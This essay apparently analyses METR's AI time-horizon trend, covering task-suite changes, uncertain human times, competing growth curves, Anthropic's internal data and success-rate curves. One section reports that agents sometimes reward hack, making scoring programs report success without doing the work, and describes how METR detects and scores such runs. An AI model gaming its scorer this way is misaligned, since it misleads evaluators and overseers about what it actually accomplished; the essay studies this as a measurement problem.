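Wide intervals around the estimates were the first sign of a problem. On TH1.0, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 21 hours, more than four times the estimate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR attributed this high limit to a shortage of data. The additional long tasks in TH1.1 reduced the ratio to 2.3, but only for Opus 4.5. The interval for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

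The lower end of that range would mean almost no progress over Opus 4.5, and the upper end would mean a more than thirteenfold gain. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether growth had really sped up in early 2026. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could have changed the Opus 4.6 estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

An invented example shows how much one task can change the estimated horizon. Suppose the longest tasks in the suite are ten tasks of 16 hours, and an agent succeeds in 60% of its runs on them. A curve fitted to this group alone, with the same steepness as before, gives a horizon of about 26 hours. If the agent instead always fails one of the ten tasks that it had always completed, the group's success rate drops to 50% and the horizon to 16 hours. In a real fit, results on shorter tasks would reduce the change, but any estimate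 of where success falls to 50% beyond the longest tasks would still depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, the model reached roughly 16 hours, the upper edge of the range METR could measure. The same day, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1. The figure is best read as a lower bound, and it cannot show whether growth sped up or slowed after Opus 4.6.

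METR's chart also omits some models. At the time of that update, METR had no time horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. With so few points at the top of the chart, a missing model can noticeably change a trend fitted to recent months.

#### Guessed human times

People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1, and METR relied on estimates of how long the other 26 take people. An error that applies equally to every task would change all horizons by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged, but an error confined to long tasks affects only the strongest models. If the estimates for long tasks were twice the true times, the newest models' horizons would be overstated by up to one doubling, while estimates that were too short would understate growth.

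Timing more people is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to attempt one. Three attempts at each of ten such tasks would take 4,800 hours, nearly twice the total human time behind the 2025 paper. If people failed half their attempts, as they did on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, METR would need about 9,600 hours to get 30 usable times.

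#### Scoring runs in which the agent cheats

Agents sometimes make the scoring program report success without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review each suspicious run before METR scores it.

Any way METR scores runs in which the agent cheated can bias the time horizon. Counting them as failures makes the horizon too short if the agent could have completed some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the agent with work it did not do. Leaving them out could also overstate the agent's ability, because agents may cheat most often on tasks that are too hard for them.

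METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings, or almost a year and a half of growth at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The two higher figures are also far above 16 hours, the longest horizon for which METR considers TH1.1 reliable. The results for this model therefore can't establish whether the trend held in mid-2026.

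### The update of November 2026

METR meant its next suite, TH2, to once again include tasks that the best agents fail. In their November post on public models, Kinniment and colleagues say capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as tasks that are more open-ended. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, though the models did worse on tasks that require judgment.

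The Information reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. That is somewhat longer than the 89 days since 2024 on TH1.1 and nearly the same as the 109 days on TH1.0. The January change from TH1.0 to TH1.1 shifted the estimate by a similar amount, so this difference between suites is not evidence of a slowdown.

Projecting the earlier trends forward is a better test. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a corrected horizon of 293 minutes. The table projects that value one year forward at each of the earlier doubling times.

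| Trend | Doubling time | Implied horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, the 2025 paper | 207 days | 17 hours |
| Since 2023, TH1.1 | 131 days | 34 hours |
| Since 2024, TH1.0 | 109 days | 50 hours |
| Since 2024, TH1.1 | 89 days | 84 hours |

The reported horizon of one work week, about 40 hours, is more than double what the original trend of doubling every seven months implies, and about half what the steepest trend does. It best fits a doubling time of about four months.

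This comparison is imprecise. The starting value is uncertain enough that its January interval alone allows doubling times from about three to seven months. The end value is rounded and comes from a different suite. A trend fitted to many models is less sensitive to one starting point, but the change of suite affects it too.

Two other estimates suggest a similar figure. Ajeya Cotra recalls in Planned Obsolescence that in January 2026 she forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. The reported work week is therefore near the top of the range she thought likely. Naam relays an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Because long tasks are scarce, Todd worked from Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines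 results from many tests. He assumes that the past relation between such an index and the time horizon still holds at lengths METR's older suite could not check. Agreement between the two figures makes a large error less likely, but both depend on the same early METR data.

The evidence favours continued exponential growth on timed tasks through most of 2026, at a pace clearly faster than the trend of doubling every seven months. It is too imprecise to distinguish a doubling time of three months from one of four and a half. The published values do not show the doubling time shrinking, as it would if growth were superexponential, or growth flattening, as it would near a ceiling.

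### Other tasks and other ways of timing them

METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so the trend might not hold on other tasks. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of problems from large open-source projects. They again found exponential growth, but the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models released in 2024.

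METR attributes at least part of the steeper trend on SWE-bench Verified to the benchmark's human times, which are estimates of how long an engineer already familiar with the code would need. These estimates were especially short for the easiest problems, compared with the times METR's contractors took. Weak models solve mainly easy problems, so their horizons came out too short, which made the later rise look steeper. The guessed times for METR's longest tasks could distort its own trend in a similar way.

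METR later compared nine benchmarks from different domains and found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed widely between domains. METR expects a single model's horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. An employer can therefore infer little from a one-week software horizon about the length of task the same agent could complete in another occupation.

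The recent acceleration may cover fewer kinds of tasks than the overall growth in capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning because computers can easily check the answers, and AI companies have deliberately tried to improve their models in them. Epoch AI did not see the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark on which models had no external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for that benchmark, too little to rule out a change of pace.

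Automatic scoring also excludes much ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on the messier half of these tasks but improved at a similar rate on both halves. This supports the view that progress on messy tasks lags by a constant delay rather than falling further behind, but only over a narrow range of messiness, because even the messier half was scored automatically. Naam argues that any test with mechanical scoring favours clear-cut tasks, even in computer science.

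How long a task takes a person also depends heavily on how familiar they are with the work. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of METR's own code changes to make, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. If the same ratio applied to longer tasks, an agent with a horizon of one 40-hour week based on contractors' times would have a horizon of two to eight hours based on maintainers' times. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would need another 8 to 15 months to reach a one-week horizon based on maintainers' times.

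## Whether the data can tell one growth curve from another

A doubling time describes growth well only if the growth is exponential. METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of its horizons, which gives a doubling time even if the points curve upwards or downwards. Other analysts have fitted some curves to the same horizons that flatten within a year or two, and others that rise faster than any exponential.

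### A curve that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂))).

Here h is the 50% horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The other two parameters set how steep the curve is and when it rises. The horizon grows fastest, in minutes per month, at the inflection point, where it has reached half the ceiling. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

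They also propose a reason for a plateau. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

"Base" covers what a model gains from its size, its data and ordinary training. "Reasoning" covers what it gains from training to work through a problem in writing before answering, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The reasoning term is zero for models without such training. If base ability stalls at 20 minutes while the factor in brackets rises from 1 to 10, the horizon still grows from 20 to 200 minutes.

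Each technology follows its own sigmoid, with a fitted inflection point of 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning began to drive growth just as gains from base ability were slowing, so the two together looked like a single exponential. Growth would continue only if another breakthrough of similar size arrived.

Ge and colleagues prove a simplified version of this for any number of technologies with evenly spaced inflection points. Growth starts as exponential, slows each time a technology passes its inflection point, and stops after the last one. The growth rate can only fall in that version, but METR's trend became steeper in 2024. The fitted model can reproduce the steeper trend because its reasoning term switches on partway through.

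### Errors in minutes and errors in proportion

Ge and colleagues compare the curves by their mean squared error, in minutes squared.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Base times reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base times reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 |
| Base times reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

The gap between 27 and 340 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the table scores every curve by squared error in minutes, which is what the single sigmoid was fitted to minimise. METR fits its line to logarithms, so that line minimises proportional errors instead.

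Measuring error in squared minutes gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. METR's exponential has a total squared error of about 5,100 over the 15 models, which a single miss of 71 minutes would be enough to produce. Errors on early models hardly count, even when they are proportionally large. For example, a sigmoid that follows the 2025 horizons closely and levels off near 200 minutes gives the first GPT-4 a horizon of less than half a minute, while METR measured 5.4 minutes. That is more than a tenfold error, but it adds less than 30 to the sigmoid's total of about 410.

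The last row of the table shows that the scores are weak evidence for choosing between the curves. The product of two exponentials reduces to METR's curve when γ₂ is zero, so it would fit at least as well if both had been fitted in the same way. It scores eight times worse because Ge and colleagues fitted their product models to agents' successes and failures on individual tasks, then compared the results with the horizons.

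They acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair because the curves minimise different errors, and they note that their product models have more parameters than METR's line. They also judge every curve on the same points they used to fit it. They say they are not offering a forecast and that continued exponential growth is plausible. Their aim is to show that such forecasts are fragile.

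The sigmoid fit is also fragile, since only three of the 15 models came out after its supposed inflection point. Shashwat Goel (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, counted just 14 tasks with human times between one and four hours, the range that contains both the inflection point and the best models' progress during 2025.

### Later models against the ceiling

Models released since then provide a better test than any score on the old data. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for models released on either side of June 2025, with 92 minutes for o3 and 110 for Grok 4. The sigmoid must therefore have been at about 100 minutes at its inflection point in June. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so the ceiling here is about 200 minutes.

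Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the last model in the fit. The Decoder gives its time horizon on the same suite, TH1.0, as 4 hours 49 minutes, which is 45% above the curve's ceiling. The confidence interval started at 110 minutes, well below the ceiling, so this result alone does not refute the curve.

Horizons did not level off where the single sigmoid predicted. METR measured later models only on TH1.1, which lengthened o3's horizon by 29% and GPT-5's by 55%. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by 55% to allow for this gives about 310 minutes, or 5.2 hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was slightly above the adjusted ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least three times the adjusted ceiling, and the work week reported in November 2026 is nearly eight times that ceiling.

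The product model allows more growth. Ge and colleagues found that its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. If the horizon was one hour in early 2025 and doubles every seven months, it reaches about five hours by then. Both technologies would then be past their inflection points, so each could at most double again, and the horizon could at most quadruple, to about 20 hours. Adjusting for the change of suite raises this limit to about 31 hours. The reported horizon of a work week is longer still, but it is a rounded figure from a different suite, so it is less decisive evidence against this model.

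Agents' capability could still plateau at a much greater task length, because growth towards a ceiling looks exponential until the ceiling is fairly close, as in the error-floor model.

### Four curves through the same points

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compared the candidate curves more evenly by fitting them all the same way to the same outcomes. He used item response theory, a method researchers developed for school tests. A class may score badly because the students are weak or because the questions are hard, so the method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. In his version, the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it, but tasks that take the same time can differ in difficulty.

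He then modeled the growth of ability over time with four different curves. A straight line means the horizon grows exponentially. With a quadratic, ability grows faster over time, with a power law its growth can speed up or slow down, and with a saturating curve it levels off. All four curves were about equally accurate at predicting results left out of the fit, but their forecasts of when the 50% horizon will reach two much longer task lengths differ widely.

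| Growth of ability | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss chose 125 years because the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, associates that length with a fully automated programmer. His data ended with GPT-5.2, so the table is more useful for comparing the curves than as a current forecast. Each curve also has a wide 95% range for the 125-year horizon, from June 2031 to October 2033 on the straight line and from July 2028 to March 2032 on the quadratic.

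An example shows why the data cannot yet separate these shapes. Suppose one horizon doubles every four months, while another takes four months to double the first time and 10% less time for each doubling after that. After a year, the second horizon is only 1.3 times as long as the first. The gap reaches a factor of two after about 17 months, but the estimate of a single model's horizon can easily be wrong by that much. After two years, the second horizon is 6.5 times as long, and the curves are easy to tell apart.

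Thomas Kwa of METR replied that models from before 2024 would probably favour a straight line or a power law that bends slightly upwards. Moss then added the older models. All four curves still fitted about equally well, but the series now had a visible kink that no smooth curve followed closely. He would have liked to try two straight lines that meet around the release of o1, representing a one-time increase in pace followed by steady growth, but he did not fit them. A smooth fit can easily make such an increase look like continuous acceleration.

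### The case for accelerating growth

The AI Futures Project expects horizons to grow faster than exponentially. The usual reason, which Todd gives, is that an agent able to plan and correct its errors over several weeks already has most of the skills it needs to do so over several months. Going from one month to two should therefore take less new ability than going from one hour to two. Using AI to do AI research could shorten the doubling time further.

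If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of 3.6 months, the horizon would become infinite after three years. An infinite horizon means only that the agent's success rate stays above 50% however long the task is, as it does in the two-state model of errors and repairs.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines when feedback of this kind leads to such a date. The standard model is

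dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is the capability of AI systems. Growth is exponential if r is exactly 1. If r is greater than 1, A becomes infinite on a finite date. When AI systems do all the research, a common economic model gives r = 1 + λ − β. Here λ is below 1 if extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, for example, r is 1.3 and growth is explosive.

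Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of formula. If growth follows dA/dt = A log A, capability eventually outgrows every exponential but is finite on every date. He also argues that the generation time, which is the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, matters more than earlier models allow. Growth can reach a vertical asymptote only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero, and accelerating growth would probably end when developers could shorten it no further. In the example with shrinking doublings, after just under three years the horizon would have to double in less than a week, which may be faster than anyone could train and test a new model. But Ord's A stands for capability or efficiency, and nobody has established how either converts into time horizon.

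Moss tried a curve that becomes infinite at a certain date, but METR's results offer little support for any specific date because they did not move his estimate from where his starting assumptions had put it. Under his power law, growth slower than exponential fits the data poorly, but he did not test a one-time change in the pace of growth.

AI 2027's superexponential line, a popular version of the forecast, did badly in an early test. In August 2025, a commenter in the discussion started by tdo noted that the line showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes. One of the scenario's authors replied that the line was a simplified version of the group's model, and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the model itself. Claude Opus 4.5, the last model METR added to its old series that year, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about a ninth of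 the four hours forecast.

A different measure does show explosive growth. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that people also fail more often at longer tasks, and defines the horizon as the task length up to which an agent is more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The trend suggests, with substantial uncertainty, that agents will match people at every task length in 2026 or 2027.

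This measure becomes infinite once the agent's success curve no longer crosses the human one, even if the agent has been improving steadily, so an explosion would partly result from how the measure is defined. In an exchange under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the analyst who proposed the measure maintained that it grows hyperbolically, reaching infinity at a finite date, but accepted that METR's own horizons are probably exponential. A critic in the same exchange expected growth to stay exponential until the last few doublings.

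### How errors in the measure bend the curve

The horizons are themselves estimates, and errors that affect only the newest ones can make steady growth look like acceleration.

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note for METR (2026), the statistician Alexander Barry tested how much reasonable changes to the analysis would change the time horizon estimates. The changes most affected the estimate for Opus 4.6, for which the task suite was nearly too easy.

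| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| A different shape for the success curve | Up to 35% shorter for recent models |
| Private tasks only | 40% shorter for Opus 4.6 |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10% to 15% shorter for recent models |
| Correction for noise in human times | Roughly 25% to 40% shorter for Opus 4.6, very uncertain |

The shape of the success curve matters because agents sometimes fail easy tasks. Under METR's formula, an agent with a 12-hour horizon is nearly certain to complete a task of a few minutes. When the agent occasionally fails one, the fitting program flattens the whole curve to make the failure less improbable, which lengthens the horizon, just as METR's regularisation mistake did. Barry demonstrated this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This improved Opus 4.6's results, but its 50% horizon fell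 from 12 hours to 9.

Noise in the human times adds to the problem. He estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Some tasks appear to be the longest in the suite only because their times are too high, so the horizons of the strongest agents are probably too long. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data list the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

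To correct for the noise, Barry added more noise to the data, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This shortened Opus 4.6's horizon to about 7 hours 40 minutes but made little difference to models before Opus 4.5. With private tasks only, the corrected horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, close to the lower end of METR's interval.

The effect on the doubling time can be large when a trend covers a short period. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.6 a year later, METR's published horizons imply a doubling about every 3.2 months. The figure is 3.9 months with Barry's noise correction and roughly 4.7 with private tasks only. These corrections all weaken the case for acceleration in early 2026. Barry does not recommend any one of them, and he considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

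#### Human time and difficulty for AI

METR's formula also assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. In a note for METR (January 2026), Thomas Kwa suggested that a more flexible curve would be better. He explained that METR had kept the simple formula partly because it is easy to understand.

Drew Nguyen and Fithian fitted such a curve in October 2026. They used a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and required it never to fall as human time rises. The same spline converts human time into difficulty for all 26 AI models in their data. It is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is only slightly harder for agents than a 3-minute one. A small gain in ability can therefore move an agent's horizon across most of this range, multiplying it several times.

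The spline predicted held-out results better than a straight line on all 12 measures. It mainly changed the estimates for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and moved some outside METR's 95% intervals. The two methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest models, so using the spline affects the GPT-4 era much more than the disputed growth of 2025 and 2026.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability score without converting it into time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. They conclude that METR's chart may in effect show general ability at software tasks, labelled in minutes. They do not dispute the exponential trend, because the horizon estimates don't use release dates.

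Their result makes forecasts beyond the current task suite less certain. They warn that nobody knows how difficulty rises with human completion time for tasks longer than about 30 hours. If the relation flattens again, the horizon will rise sharply even if ability grows steadily, as the superexponential account predicts. If it steepens, the horizon's growth will slow as though it were approaching a ceiling. Researchers will need data from longer tasks to tell whether the agents or the tasks caused the change.

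#### Uncertain human times

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human times separately in November. METR treats each task's human time as exact, but the reanalysis accounted for failed attempts, tasks that very few people had tried, and tasks whose times were only guessed.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which is less than two weeks if the doubling time is about four months. The horizons changed much more. Including failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make them 2.3 times longer or shorter. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

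If horizons double every four months, multiplying or dividing all of them by 2.3 would shift the date of any given horizon by nearly five months without changing the slope. ErnestScribbler describes a bias that could affect the slope but can't be tested with the available data. If METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons have grown faster than METR's trend shows.

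### A second scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a partial check because it combines many benchmarks without using how long tasks take humans, so errors in METR's task lengths don't affect it. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. It finds a similar change in METR's horizons, whose growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both dates roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

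A break of this kind can depend on how analysts select the data. If companies release models more often, the record can advance in smaller, more frequent steps, which may look like faster progress. Epoch AI therefore selected the data in four ways, including one that removes this effect by drawing a straight line between successive records. It fitted eight growth curves to each selection, and its main conclusions held in all four. A change of pace in 2024 is thus better supported than smooth acceleration or a plateau.

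The index also offers some evidence on whether base ability has levelled off. Epoch AI separately lists the best models without reasoning. Their top score rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 134.3 in October, but only to 135.8 by February 2025. The slowdown began close to November 2024, the inflection point that Ge and colleagues estimated for base ability. However, a single score is uncertain by several points, which is more than the whole gain after October, and developers had begun to put their effort into reasoning models.

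#### Anthropic's unreleased models

The strongest evidence of a recent change in pace comes from Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

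Much of the evidence comes from unreleased models. thezvi notes that the public models alone could also support a different reading, in which Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026, make that reading much harder to defend. An earlier Anthropic estimate that did not include all of these models was about 1.7.

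METR also gave reasons why its figure could be wrong. Infobae reports that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. Staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

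The same scores can also support opposite conclusions. Some observers thought Mythos was on trend, while others saw six months of progress in about two months. A commenter under a post by Todd pointed out that both views rest on Anthropic's own figures, which were converted to Epoch's scale for one of them.

Public time horizons do not yet show a doubling in the pace of growth. On TH1.0, the horizons of models released since 2024 doubled every 109 days. If the horizon had sped up as much as Anthropic's index, AECI, it would have doubled about every 57 days, and Opus 4.5's 289 minutes on that suite would have become about 400 hours within a year. The reported figure for November 2026 is about 40 hours. The speed-up may be mostly in models that METR's public chart leaves out, or a faster rise in AECI may not produce an equally fast rise in time horizon.

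Outsiders cannot settle this from METR's report because it is heavily redacted. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a defence of the redactions by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. If Anthropic releases its internal models, outsiders will be able to compare their time horizons with the existing trend. If the horizons fall on that trend, the doubled pace was probably specific to Anthropic's index.

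## How success falls as tasks get longer

The steady exponential account and the reliability-lag account differ mainly on the part of the success curve near 100%. METR publishes horizons only at 50% and 80% success, so anyone estimating a 99% horizon has to assume a shape for the curve and extend it.

### A constant chance of failure

In May 2025, Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed the simplest shape, a constant hazard for every minute of human time. An agent's success rate on a task of length t is then

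S = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. Ord compares h to the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task always squares the chance of success.

The curve has only one parameter, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. The horizon at success rate p is

h_p = h × ln p / ln 0.5.

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 0.15 times, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times, or about one seventieth. The 99.9% horizon is about a tenth of the 99% horizon. With a doubling time of seven months, Ord calculated that the 80% horizon reaches any given length about one year after the 50% horizon does, the 99% horizon about four years after, and the 99.9% horizon about six. At the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, those delays shrink to about 6, 22 and 34 months.

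Ord drew this curve over METR's results for six agents. He judged that it fitted about as well overall as METR's two-parameter curve, though he did not test this formally. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. He considered that close enough to the curve's 0.32, given the noise in the data.

### A hazard that falls with length

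Human success rates on METR's tasks did not follow Ord's curve. People succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, the rate at 12 hours would be 0.4%. Ord's essay gives 6.25%, an arithmetic error that understates the difference. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the graph might combine people of different ability.

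Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. He was thinking of a puzzle in biology. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person but does not get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals have evolved better ways to correct errors. He wanted to know whether agents' hazard also falls as tasks get longer. The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying failure times, allows for this. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

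S = 2^(−(t/h)^κ).

The hazard falls with length if the shape parameter κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's.

Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for the human testers. The human value gives a 22% success rate at 12 hours, which agrees with the graph. In February 2026, Ord added a note to his essay accepting that agents probably do not have a constant hazard and that their hazard falls as tasks get longer.

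For a given 50% horizon, a lower κ means more success on very long tasks but more failure on short ones. Some of the human testers' early failures may have had little to do with skill. Epoch AI notes that METR's payment scheme gave testers a reason to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Testers who quit early would make the human hazard look high at first and low later, which is the pattern a small κ describes.

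Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the overall hazard appear to fall even if it is constant within every task. The falling hazard therefore doesn't show that agents become more dependable as they work through a task. Each point on the curve comes from different tasks, so the curve can't be used to measure the hazard within any one of them.

The shape of the curve also affects how much agents' horizons grow when they make fewer errors. Ord argued that, whatever the shape, if horizons at all success rates grow by the same factor, the hazard must have fallen by that factor. This is exact only when the hazard is constant. With κ at 0.7, halving the hazard at every length makes every horizon 2.7 times as long.

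### Three curves for one agent

METR's own curve is a log-logistic,

S = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets the steepness. As Barry's note for METR sets out, the horizon at success rate p is

h_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

An agent's estimated 99% horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. If its 50% horizon is 16 hours, or 960 minutes, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of 0.0145 × 960, or about 14 minutes. A log-logistic curve with β = 1 gives 960/99, or about 10 minutes. A Weibull curve with κ = 0.7 gives 0.0145^(1/0.7) × 960, or just over 2 minutes.

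| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Success on a 64-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5 hours 9 minutes | 14 minutes | 83 seconds | 6% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 58 seconds | 20% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.7 | 3 hours 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 5 seconds | 16% |

The 80% horizons in the table differ by a factor of 1.6, the 99% horizons by a factor of 6, and the 99.9% horizons by a factor of 16. Even within Hamilton's range for leading models, the 99% horizon varies from about 50 seconds at κ = 0.6 to nearly 9 minutes at κ = 0.9.

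METR's data are not enough to show which curve is right. Hamilton compared the Weibull and log-logistic fits for 14 language models, and each curve fit better for seven of them. A combined analysis of all the models slightly favoured the log-logistic. The two curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success, where METR has most of its information, but at very high success rates Hamilton's Weibull horizons were at most a tenth as long as the log-logistic ones. He estimates that researchers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at failure rates of around 0.01%.

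An agent would have to complete about 300 different tasks of similar length without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 99%. METR's whole TH1.1 suite has only 228 tasks, and they range from a few seconds to about 30 hours. Any published 99% horizon therefore depends mostly on the assumed curve relating success rate to task length.

### Has the 80% horizon kept pace?

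The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon should stay constant under the steady exponential account and fall under the reliability-lag account.

The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons was steady up to early 2025. In the first version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. METR bases its expectation that stricter horizons will keep pace on this similarity, but the figures for leading models since then give it weaker support.

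| Model | Release | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | TH1.0 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | TH1.0 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | TH1.0 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | TH1.1, corrected | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 0.10 |

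METR measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 on the same suite. From the first model to the second, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, but the 80% horizon less than doubled. The Decoder concluded that Opus 4.5 was mainly better at longer tasks. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was slightly shorter than GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 32 minutes, though both models were released the same month.

The ratio for a single model can also change a lot between versions of the analysis. Kwa later gave METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 as 42 minutes instead of 27. The ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon rose from less than a tenth on TH1.0 to about a seventh on TH1.1.

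In his original 2025 forecast, Ord expected agents to reach 80% success within 14 months on tasks they could then complete half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 59-minute tasks half the time, and Opus 4.6 reached 80% on tasks of that length within 12 months, slightly sooner than Ord expected. But the 50% horizon grew much faster than he had assumed. It doubled about 3.6 times in those 12 months, whereas his forecast allowed for a delay of only two doublings. The delay may therefore have been longer than he expected when measured in doublings.

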